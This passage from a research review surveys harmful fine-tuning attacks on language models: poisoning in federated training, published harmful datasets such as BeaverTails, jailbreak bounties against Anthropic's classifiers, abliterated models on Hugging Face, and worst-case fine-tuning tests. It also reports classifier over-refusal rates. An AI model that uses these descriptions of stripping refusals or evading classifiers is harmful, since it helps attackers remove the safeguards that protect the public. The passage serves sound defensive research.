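Data from an outside model worked best, and left the models safer than they would have been without any attack. The existing dataset helped far less, especially with WildChat. Surprisingly, the damaged model could itself generate data that repaired most of the damage. This fits the view that fine-tuning changes a model's behavior much more than its knowledge, since the model could evidently still write a refusal when reminded. But self-repair reduced helpfulness from 4.14 to 3.73 in the first column.

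The test has one flaw. In half of the runs, the attack data and the repair data used the same generated harmful requests, so the server trained the model to refuse the exact requests that the attackers had used. A real server would not have those requests. The repair worked about as well against attacks that used BeaverTails, whose requests came from elsewhere, so the overlap cannot explain much of the success.

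"Repair" is also a slightly misleading word, because the target had few safeguards to restore. When Ye and colleagues applied the same treatment to a WildChat model that nobody had attacked, data from the outside model raised its score from 43.27 to 74.62. The models treated after the two attacks scored 82.12 and 72.50. A server that finishes with proper safety training therefore probably gets a model with roughly the same score whether or not there were attackers.

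Li, Ngai and colleagues found that a step like this is necessary because honest training did not undo the damage. In one experiment on chat models, three hostile clients took part for the first five rounds and then left. By then the models answered up to 57% of the harmful requests in one test and 65% in another, and these rates barely changed during the rounds of honest training that followed. A few final rounds of safety training brought the rates below 10%.

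The two groups disagree about whether safety training reduces a model's other abilities. In Li, Ngai and colleagues' experiment, it lowered one model's accuracy by up to 3% on medical questions and 20% on mathematics. Ye and colleagues saw no such loss when they trained on a mixture of chat and programming data. Their repaired model solved 29 of 164 programming problems, compared with 28 for the model without an attack and 24 for the attacked one. This may be because their repair set included normal data, whereas Li, Ngai and colleagues used only conversations about harmlessness. Neither group reports whether the repaired models refused harmless requests that look harmful, a side effect that Bianchi and colleagues found.

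Clients who are willing to cooperate could instead screen their data before training. In *FedDetox*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider clients who unknowingly hold harmful examples, for instance in old chat logs. Each device runs a small classifier with 25 million parameters, trained on the judgments of a safety model with 8 billion. When the classifier flags a request, the device makes a refusal the preferred answer and the original answer the one to avoid. Checking only the request is enough here, because if the original answer was already a refusal, replacing it with another does no harm.

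In the test, 40% of the data was harmful. Training on it raised the share of AdvBench requests that a small chat model answered harmfully from 10.8% to 30.8%. Screening lowered the share to 14.0%, while only deleting the flagged examples lowered it to 25.6%, so most of the benefit came from the refusals. Screening only partly restored the model's score on a truthfulness test, which was 45.8% after training on clean data, 33.9% after training on the unscreened mixture and 38.9% with screening. A hostile client could switch the classifier off, so screening protects only against accidents.

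### Stronger targets and fewer attackers

Llama 2 was nearly a year old when Ye and colleagues first posted their study in June 2024, and their honest clients contributed little safety data. A small share of safety data might have made a large difference. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), which studies a different attack, used a similar arrangement of clients with 500 examples each, but 3% of those examples were safety data. It reports an MD-Judge score of 95 before any attack, compared with 66 or 43 for Ye and colleagues' models.

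Later results show that the attack also works on models that are safer to begin with. Li, Ngai and colleagues attacked four chat models that initially answered fewer than 4% of harmful requests. With hostile clients in the group, and clients training the most common type of adapter, most of the models answered more than 70% within 20 rounds. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen's score fell from 96.15 without an attack to 44.23 when 30% of clients were hostile and used public data. Qwen held up better than Llama when only 20% of clients were hostile, scoring 66.92 compared with Llama's 20.77.

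The assumed share of attackers is harder to defend. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that studies of federated learning routinely assume far too many. An attacker with a quarter of the users of Google's keyboard app, for example, would control about 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% or less realistic for attackers who can only tamper with data, and found that attacks at that scale barely affected the models they tested. Ye and colleagues also ran their attack with 50 and 100 clients, but they kept the hostile share at 30%, so they didn't test the effect of a few attackers among many clients.

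A large share of hostile clients is more plausible when the clients are organisations, because one hostile member out of ten is already 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues think this is unlikely too, since such partners sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their systems. They also found data poisoning ineffective in this setting. But they studied attackers trying to make ordinary classifiers less accurate, which directly opposes what the model learns from honest clients. Honest chat data may contain very little about harmful requests, so it would do less to counteract an attack on refusals.

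Ye and colleagues' results with fewer attackers fit this account. They report these results only for the phrase search, with WildChat and public harmful data. The score was 79.04 without attackers, 54.81 with one hostile client out of ten, 36.15 with two and 38.65 with three. One attacker therefore did more than half as much damage as three, despite taking part in only about 30 of the 100 rounds. The defences Krum and DnC did worse than the plain average against one attacker but much better against two, so small differences between runs probably mean little.

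Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Ghost in the Cloud* that a single hostile participant can substantially weaken a model's existing safeguards. They also found two checks that catch the simple form of the attack. The server can measure how well each uploaded model does its ordinary task, and it can send the model harmful requests and inspect the answers. The second check suits unaligned data because it tests for the behaviour the attacker is trying to teach, even when the model's parameters look ordinary. It is not enough on its own, because Tang and colleagues built a variant of the attack that usually escaped both checks.

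## Harmful examples that defenders create and publish

Ye and colleagues took the public data for their federated attack from BeaverTails, a dataset that safety researchers built to make models safer. Defenders need unaligned data for their work, and when they publish it, attackers can download it. Defenders also label the data carefully, which makes it more useful to both sides.

### What defenders use harmful examples for

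The most obvious use of harmful examples is to train refusals. Aligned data is enough for this, and it contains harmful requests but no harmful answers. However, many developers also train on comparisons, in which a model learns that one reply is better than another, and the worse reply is often harmful. Data about helpfulness can't replace these comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that a scoring model trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and that the reverse was also true. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, a chatbot trained on both kinds of comparison was significantly more harmless than one trained on helpfulness alone.

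A harmfulness classifier needs both harmful and harmless examples to learn the boundary between them. Researchers who study harmful fine-tuning need unaligned data to carry out the attacks they want to stop. Some defences also use such data. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a defence for hosted fine-tuning services that compares how a model processes harmful answers and refusals while it trains on a customer's data. They assume that the provider keeps a set of each, and mention BeaverTails as a source of both.

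### Anthropic's two collections

Bai and colleagues' dataset, known as HH-RLHF, consists of conversations between crowdworkers and language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters. At each turn the worker received two replies. Workers collecting helpfulness data chose the more helpful one, while those collecting harmlessness data tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful one. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, roughly four per conversation. Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as harmful, and its researchers agreed with their choices only about 63% of the time.

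A preference model trained on such data gives every reply a score s. The predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a reply that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a model trained on the comparisons learns which of two replies is less harmful, but not whether either is acceptable.

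In the HH-RLHF harmlessness data, the reply marked as less harmful was often still harmful. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues audited about 4,200 of the conversations and sorted these preferred replies. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were preferred because the alternative was worse. A developer who treats the preferred replies as examples of safe behaviour will therefore train partly on unaligned data. This may have happened often, since the researchers counted more than 200 models trained on HH-RLHF.

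An attacker can also use the labels in HH-RLHF to find the more harmful reply in each pair, but that reply may still be vague, wrong or mild. Some workers considered a conversation about alphabet soup harmful, and the labels don't distinguish such conversations from ones about violent crime.

Anthropic's other collection has more informative labels. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 conversations in which 324 crowdworkers tried to make models misbehave. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) After each conversation, the worker rated the attempt's success from 0 (none) to 4. A preference model scored the harmfulness of the replies, and reviewers tagged 1,000 of the conversations by topic.

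These labels let researchers study which attacks worked and train classifiers on the results. They also save an attacker from reading through many failures, since workers reported success in only about 35% of attempts. One reason Ganguli and colleagues give for releasing the data is that the annotations make it "easy to filter, analyze, and navigate". Their reasons against release include the risk that people could use the data to train harmful models.

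The ratings are also noisy. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with one another and the original worker was a kappa of only 0.32, or 0.49 after the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Ganguli and colleagues also doubted that all the workers had the expertise to judge answers about weapons or chemistry. A high rating therefore means that the model complied, but is only weak evidence that its instructions would work.

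### BeaverTails

For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) took the opening questions from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations and from one other collection, and had a small public model write several answers to each. More than 70 crowdworkers then checked each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, financial crime and self-harm. A pair counted as safe only if it was free of risk in all 14.

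The dataset contains 333,963 labelled entries, of which 55.36% are labelled unsafe. These entries cover 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, built on 16,851 questions. Most pairs appear several times because several workers labelled them. Workers agreed on the safety label about 82% of the time, much more often than Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own workers on which of two replies was better.

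In BeaverTails, workers ranked the answers to each question separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. As Ji and colleagues explain, a thorough answer about making an illegal drug would rank as helpful but still count as extremely harmful. The safety label also sets a fixed boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers, which rankings alone don't provide. Ji and colleagues trained a model to score safe answers below zero and unsafe ones above it, and it put 95.6% of the test answers on the correct side of zero.

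Defenders need both kinds of label to train a model that is helpful without being harmful. An attacker can use the same labels to filter a mixed collection down to unaligned data with little further work. Defenders also filter this way when they simulate attacks. *Representation Noising* (2024), which proposes a defense against harmful fine-tuning of open models, kept only the unsafe questions with unsafe answers and paired each with a refusal. That left 18,106 examples, about 180 times as many as in the largest attacks by Qi and colleagues.

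### Generating the data instead

Collecting such data from people is expensive. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that their crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, and that the full cost, including engineering and computing, was at least ten times that. Data collected this way is also slow to update when a new danger appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic generates the data with models instead. The data is meant to help stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, in conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

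1. Researchers write a policy in plain language, called a constitution, that lists restricted and permitted content. One on chemical weapons restricts advice on acquiring certain chemicals and permits explanations of school chemistry.
2. An internal model with no training in refusal writes requests across these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
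3. The researchers vary the examples, for instance by translating or rephrasing them, and add a stock of ordinary harmless text.
4. They train two classifiers on the result. One checks the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each token estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there.

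When the policy changes, the researchers can generate new data to match. The permitted categories are as important as the restricted ones, because a classifier trained only on examples of harmful chemistry may block all chemistry.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of the jailbreaks they reported got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the guarded prototype they attacked would also have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which made it impractical.

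An improved version, built to block content about chemical weapons, had a longer list of permitted content, more varied training examples and new thresholds. It blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It used 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, though the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The evidence for the improved version is weaker than for the prototype, because no human testers attacked the improved version directly.

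Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper successor. Further testing had found gaps in the original design, and experts outside the bounty programme also broke an intermediate version, with considerable effort. The successor judges each answer together with the request that led to it. A very simple classifier, called a linear probe, reads the guarded model's internal activity during every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. For these, the final score is

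score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The table compares four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live traffic refused | Computing cost (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, request and answer judged separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
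| Answer judged with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computing is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the original design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with a roughly 12% chance of finding one or none. Still, testers found no universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,736 hours.

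Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original. But Cunningham and colleagues' own rebuild of the original design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement cannot come from the new design. Both designs now refuse ordinary users very rarely.

This kind of classifier covers only the subjects in its policy. It can make weapons data harder to obtain from a guarded model, but *Shadow Alignment* showed that training on unaligned pairs about quite different subjects can switch off a model's refusals generally. Whether providers can use classifiers on live traffic to detect someone collecting training data is a separate problem.

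Other defenders use generated data to train the model itself. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach reasoning models to recognise why a disguised request is harmful, instead of memorising a form of refusal. They trained their main test model on 1,000 synthetic harmful requests with explanations and safe answers. Across four sets of attacks, the attacks' average success rate fell from 66.7% to 6.7%. The model's average score on five tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed about the same, at 65.2% compared with 64.7%.

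### Whether to publish

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic were unsure about releasing their red-teaming data. They argued that few groups could afford to collect it, that others could use it to build classifiers, and that openness would help the field learn about failures sooner. But someone could also train a harmful model on the data, and it might reveal weaknesses in systems already in use. The academics and company representatives they consulted generally favoured release. Ganguli and colleagues still regretted having to decide largely alone, and called for a neutral forum where researchers could settle such questions.

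If everyone tests with private data, nobody can tell whether a defence is better or merely faced an easier attack. *Representation Noising* reports a result that differences in data might explain, but it could not check this with the original examples because their creators kept them private, so it used 100 examples from BeaverTails instead. A company like Anthropic can generate the data it needs with an internal model that doesn't refuse, but a small laboratory or university may have no such model, and public data may be its only way to build a classifier.

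How much a released dataset helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could get without it. Ten examples can be enough for an attack, and anyone with a model that generates harmful text can produce that many. Defenders need far more. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers kept improving as the training set grew, and training them also required harmless examples. For ordinary harmful material, a large labelled dataset therefore probably saves defenders much more work than it saves attackers. This was less true in 2022, when fewer capable models were available to write the data.

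The argument for publishing doesn't extend to detailed, correct instructions for making weapons, which are dangerous whether someone reads them or trains a model on them. Whether to publish therefore depends on the subject and on how detailed and correct the answers are, and there are several options between releasing everything and releasing nothing.

Full release is best for replication, since anyone can repeat an experiment with the same pairs, but it cannot be reversed once people have made copies. The BeaverTails licence forbids commercial use, and Ji and colleagues condemn malicious use while admitting that it could happen, but neither measure would stop someone who planned to ignore it.

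With gated access, researchers apply to the dataset's owner, identify themselves and accept conditions. Approved groups can still check one another's results, and the owner has a record of who holds the data. But the owner has to judge the applications, and researchers without a well-known employer may find it hard to qualify. Even a small leak could also defeat the gate, because 100 pairs would be as useful to many attackers as the whole collection.

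Publishing requests without answers is a compromise that suits some purposes. Researchers can test whether a model refuses the requests, or write safe answers and train on them. But they can't use the requests alone to train a classifier to recognise harmful answers, or to simulate an attack with unaligned data. Withholding the answers also does little to stop attackers, who can have a public model supply them, as Ji and colleagues did for the questions in BeaverTails. It therefore hinders defenders who lack a generator more than attackers who have one. Requests designed to defeat safeguards can also be hazardous without answers.

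The remaining option is to publish most of the material and withhold the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic did something similar with its classifiers. Sharma and colleagues published their constitutions and described their method, but left out details that might weaken the system. They also gave testers only questions whose answers would not be dangerous to reveal. Withholding answers about weapons won't protect a model's refusals, but it does keep expert knowledge from people and models that lack it. However, it also means outsiders can't fully check a defence on the most dangerous subjects, where failure would be worst.

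This last option fits the evidence best, perhaps with gated access to the withheld part for groups that test defences against weapons misuse. Refusing to publish anything would hinder small defenders more than attackers.

### Defences tested on one corpus

A less obvious drawback of open data is that some researchers use the same dataset at every stage of an experiment. Many use BeaverTails because it is large, free and well labelled. Liu and colleagues trained their defence on harmful pairs derived from BeaverTails and simulated attacks against it with pairs from the same source. To check whether the attacked model's answers were harmful, they used a classifier that Ji and colleagues had trained on BeaverTails. *Representation Noising* likewise used its 18,106 examples for both defence and attack.

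A defence could do well in such a test by learning features specific to one dataset. A single small model from 2023 generated all the answers in BeaverTails. In the first version of the dataset, they averaged about 61 words, roughly a third of the length of the answers in *Shadow Alignment*. An attacker in 2026 would probably use a more capable model, whose answers may be longer, better organised and more specific.

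The "public" data in Ye and colleagues' study was also model-written, so their comparison was between the output of different generators. The newly generated pairs usually did more damage, which suggests that testing a defence only on BeaverTails exposes it to a somewhat weaker attack than defenders should expect.

The choice of judge adds to the uncertainty. Ji and colleagues compared their classifier with GPT-4 and with human raters on the answers of four models. The three disagreed more often about the two models with poor safety training than about the two with better training. A successful fine-tuning attack also produces a poorly behaved model, so the judge may be least reliable on the answers that decide whether a defence failed.

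Liu and colleagues also tested their defence with requests from two other benchmarks, where it improved on earlier defences by 11.25% and 9.55%, compared with 5.90% on BeaverTails. This is good evidence that its protection extends to new requests. But those benchmarks supply questions to ask the model after training, so the tests do not show how well the defence works when the harmful training pairs come from another source.

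Anthropic's tests separated training data from test data more strictly. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attacks built with techniques excluded from the training data, and Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on attacks by people whose work was not in the training data. A comparable test for fine-tuning defences would build the defence from one corpus, attack it with pairs from several unrelated generators, and score the answers with a judge trained on data from none of these sources. Until researchers do this routinely, a good score on BeaverTails shows that a defence can resist BeaverTails, but not how well it would resist pairs from a different generator.

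## Public models that no longer refuse

Anthropic wrote its classifier data with an internal model that had not been trained to refuse. An outside attacker needs a public model that won't refuse, and studies of harmful fine-tuning usually assume that one is easy to find. There is overwhelming evidence that such models exist and good evidence that people use them for crime, though nobody has measured how much. There is only indirect evidence that anyone outside research has used one to write training data for a further attack.

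### Counting the models

The main place to find these models is Hugging Face, a website where people share open-weight models. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched the site's model names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored" that suggest someone has removed a model's safeguards. By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories, each of which usually holds one model, from 1,303 accounts. Together they had at least 43.1 million downloads. For comparison, one popular ordinary model had 38.4 million by itself, and the 8,608 repositories were less than half a percent of those on the site. Downloads overstate the number of users, since the same person may download a model many times.

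The count could be too high or too low. The search terms included "role-play", which many harmless models also advertise, and Sokhansanj kept ambiguous cases. Some of the busiest accounts seem to belong to individuals who convert models into other file formats in bulk, so the total includes many versions of the same model. One account hosted 18.5% of the repositories. But a keyword search misses any model whose uploader didn't advertise the change.

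Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for those unadvertised models by tracing where models came from. A model's page may not mention safeguards but may still list a dataset known to be harmful among its training data. The researchers mapped 17,104 language models and their associated datasets, with links showing which had been made from which. They first labelled 1,218 models and 171 datasets, then trained a neural network to infer the remaining labels from each item's description and connections. The network classified 11,598 models as uncensored.

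To check the result, Lin and colleagues tested a random sample of 84 of these models, and all 84 were uncensored. If more than about 3.5% of the labels were wrong, a sample that size would have less than a 5% chance of containing no errors, so the label is probably right for at least 11,000 of the models.

However, "uncensored" here means that a model lacks safeguards, whether or not it ever had any. The most downloaded model on the list, with over 19 million downloads, is a base model that its developer released without safeguards. Base models answer questions poorly, so not every model on the list would be a useful generator.

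More recent counts use narrower labels. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models labelled "abliterated", a common term for models edited to stop refusing, compared with about 600 in 2024. In November, Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reported that more than 6,500 models had that label or either of two similar ones in July. These totals are lower than the 2025 totals because they leave out models without the labels, not because the supply has shrunk. NPR's figures are the best guide to growth because they compare the same label at two dates, though part of the tenfold rise may come from a shift towards abliteration from other methods. Researchers at a US counterterrorism centre told NPR that models with this label now outnumber those altered in other ways.

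An attacker can sometimes use a hosted model instead of downloading one. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on a large model-hosting service. By September 2026, a company was selling subscriptions to hosted models without safeguards, according to *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026).

### How often they comply

A label is only the uploader's claim, so Sokhansanj tested 20 of the altered models and five originals on 50 requests. DeepSeek R1, a language model, drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj edited them by hand. They covered subjects such as fraud, disinformation and discrimination. Sokhansanj avoided the standard public test sets because people who remove safeguards may have trained their models on them.

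The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the originals with 19.2%. One of the originals was poorly protected and complied with 39%, so the other four averaged about 14%. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as help with phishing, rose from almost none to more than 75%, one of the largest changes. Size made no consistent difference. A model with 14 billion parameters ranked sixth out of the 20, ahead of many larger ones.

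An average of 80% also means that the altered models still refused or failed about one request in five. This would make little difference to someone generating training data, who can discard the failures and ask again. Refusals concentrated in one subject would matter more. For instance, the altered models complied least often with requests for biased content, so data from them might contain little of it.

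The figures come with several limits:

- The sample was not random. Sokhansanj took models that run on hardware a consumer can buy, and favoured large and recent ones within each family. The most common size on the site was about 8 billion parameters, small enough for a good home graphics card.
- The two averages compare different groups of models. They don't show how much each of the 20 changed from its own original.
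- Some requests were harmful only under particular laws, including Chinese rules on social stability. The original models often answered these too.
- Partial answers counted as compliance, and the test did not measure whether an answer would work.

GPT-5 judged the responses, and on a sample of 300 it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time about whether the model had complied. The weakest of the five candidate judges agreed only 68.3% of the time, so the choice of judge could have changed the result considerably. The 99.7% agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because one person chose the requests, defined the categories and supplied all the human labels.

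Sokhansanj concludes that people can remove a model's safeguards without making it less capable. The evidence is that only 3.2% of the altered models' responses were empty or nonsensical. This rules out serious breakage but not a moderate loss of knowledge or accuracy.

### How capable they have become

Until recently, an attacker who wanted a public model that wouldn't refuse had to accept a fairly weak one. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026, shows how much this has changed. It has 320 billion parameters, according to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and anyone may download them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained it to find security flaws.

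In Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete, working cyberattacks without human help, much like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders five months earlier. Vonk (2026) gives the main figures in a blog post on the findings, *Open weights, no brakes*. In one test, the models had to turn a known browser flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, too small a difference to rank them. In a harder test with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while Z.ai's previous model solved none.

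Unaltered GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. But Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic also made an altered version of GLM-5.3 for about $4,400 of computing. That version refused only 2% to 12% of harmful requests and did no worse on science questions, which is better evidence that it kept its abilities than a low rate of nonsense. Other people had published altered versions within days of the model's release.

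Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that open release is dangerous, as Vonk points out, because it sells a competing product and keeps its own models' parameters private. But others have reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.3's ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" and put it about four months behind the best American models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds a somewhat longer lag. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model.

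The gap also seems to be narrowing. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two slightly older open models lagged by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Z.ai held back the parameters for two weeks after launch while it and selected security partners evaluated the model. The delay gave defenders a short head start but could not make the refusals permanent.

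All these tests concern hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack works, so they are much weaker evidence of whether GLM-5.3 would write correct answers in a field like chemistry. The strongest models are also harder to use than the small ones that make up most of the supply. GLM-5.3, for example, needs data-centre hardware. An attacker who only wants to switch off a target's refusals doesn't need such a strong model, since the small one used for BeaverTails was good enough. GLM-5.3 would be more useful to someone who wanted the pairs to contain detailed technical help, though that person could ask the model for the help directly.

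### Direct use by criminals

Lin and colleagues looked for services built on uncensored models, starting from seven public directories of AI tools. They identified 188 web applications and the 543 language models behind them. Of these models, 173 were uncensored, and 52 of the applications used at least one of them. The researchers found another 229 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub, most of which offered unrestricted chat. They also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users helped newcomers build cheap alternatives to the criminal chatbots for sale.

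According to the listings, the main uses were erotic role-play, malicious code and help with hacking. Some of the role-play involved children. Lin and colleagues count erotic role-play and storytelling in general as malicious, but much of it is legal between adults in many countries, so the 52 and 229 applications are not a count of criminal businesses.

NPR also reports that someone in a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State group said they had used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack on a building. In another case it reports, a user on a cybercrime forum who wanted help making scam calls got a recommendation for a tool that removes refusals. Neither the claim nor the forum exchange shows that a model made a crime succeed. The models' developers can't see users' prompts because the models run on private computers.

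The evidence is therefore strong that criminals seek out these models and build services on them, but weak on how many people the models have harmed and how many of the crimes would have happened without them.

### Use as generators of training data

Several parts of the third claim are well supported. People outside research laboratories train models on harmful examples and publish the results. Lin and colleagues started from datasets that included 89 they had labelled uncensored, meaning that the datasets either contained harmful material or no longer contained refusals. Their map also has a type of link for datasets that a language model wrote, so model-written data is a normal part of this practice.

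But these links do not document an attack. People may have written the harmful answers in a dataset, or the model that wrote them may have had safeguards that its user got around. Someone who trains a private copy of a model on such data and uploads it may have broken the platform's rules, but has not tampered with a hosted service or a shared project. To document the full claim, an investigator would have to show that an attacker generated harmful pairs with a model that no longer refuses and then used them against a particular target.

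Researchers have completed those steps in experiments. Yang and colleagues did so with open-weight targets in *Shadow Alignment*, and Ye and colleagues did so with a simulated federated project. Lin and colleagues also had uncensored models generate a set of questions and answers, but used it to test models rather than train them. The method clearly works, but evidence of who else uses it, and how often, is missing.

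Mills lists synthetic data generation and security testing among the uses of the $20 subscription service. This suggests that the seller expects customers to want data that ordinary models refuse to write. Those customers may not be attackers, since a company building a harmfulness classifier needs the same material.

A real incident could easily go unnoticed. An attacker may run the generator on their own computer, and the finished pairs need not carry any trace of the model that wrote them. A hosted service that found harmful pairs in a customer's upload would know that someone had tried to train on them, but often not where they came from. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that nobody produces training data this way.

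There may also be fewer cases than one would expect from the supply of generators, because an attacker who targets an open-weight model can often download a version that already complies with harmful requests, without needing any data or training. That leaves mainly attacks on hosted services and shared projects.

### What Hugging Face allows and removes

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code. Stokel-Walker explains that models without refusals were not necessarily designed for any of these purposes, so for most of them it is unclear whether the policy applies. According to Lin and colleagues, the platform acts on user reports rather than searching for violations itself.

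In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. Another altered version from the same uploader stayed up, but users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other uploaders' models that were also advertised for attacks stayed up too, including one whose creators said they had tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

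The platform has had problems with enforcement before. Journalists reported that it hosted thousands of image models of real people, made without their consent and often clearly meant for sexual content. More than a week later, the models were still available, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

A rule based on purpose is also easy to evade, because an uploader can offer the same model under a more neutral description. A rule based on behaviour would be harder to evade. For example, the platform could test whether a model complies with dangerous requests and restrict access to the most capable models that do. But testing every upload would be expensive, and a model can spread quickly once it is public. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they had identified were also on at least one of five other platforms.

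Gizmodo reports that no US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and that open models are exempt from the government's voluntary checks before release.

### The case for unrestricted models

The developer of a widely used tool for removing refusals told NPR that AI models are tools for processing and finding information, much like search engines, and that some criminals will use any tool. He objects to a handful of companies deciding what everyone may ask. He argues that if only governments and large companies have unrestricted models, the models will entrench their power.

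There are also practical arguments for models that don't refuse. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without safeguards can help catch criminals and research computer security. Police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities could help people who defend computer systems. A public model without refusals also lets small laboratories generate harmful examples for their research.

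Critics reply that these models do more than retrieve information. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism centre, has seen some altered models respond to plans for violence with cheerful encouragement, which a search engine doesn't give. He worries that this could push an isolated person further. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves but told Stokel-Walker that mass distribution makes misuse much easier.

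Andrew Arditi, whose research helped to explain how models represent refusal, said he felt "a bit torn". The disagreement is partly about who should have access. The needs of police and security researchers justify giving these models to those groups, which a platform could do by checking who applies. Checking applicants wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to gatekeepers in principle, and it would exclude some small laboratories and independent researchers.

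Woodward's point about scale is persuasive for casual misuse, because someone with no technical skill who wants help with a scam may give up if the model isn't easy to access. It is less persuasive for an attacker who plans to generate data and fine-tune another model, because that person already has most of the skills needed to alter an open model without help. Stricter hosting rules would therefore probably reduce direct misuse more than they would reduce the supply of harmful training data.

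## OpenAI's test of how far malicious fine-tuning raises a model's abilities

Most of the attacks described so far make a model willing to use knowledge it already has. An attacker with more money and skill could also try to teach the model something new. OpenAI tested this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model. The company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with existing models (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

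### How OpenAI played the attacker

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the risk of misuse from how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is a poor guide to what someone could do by retraining the model. Wallace and colleagues considered a technically skilled group with expert data, strong training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Such a group couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but it could train the finished model considerably further.

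The researchers used the larger version of gpt-oss, which has about 120 billion parameters, and trained it mainly with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and each training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to write the answers in advance, but the grader must be able to tell which answers are good.

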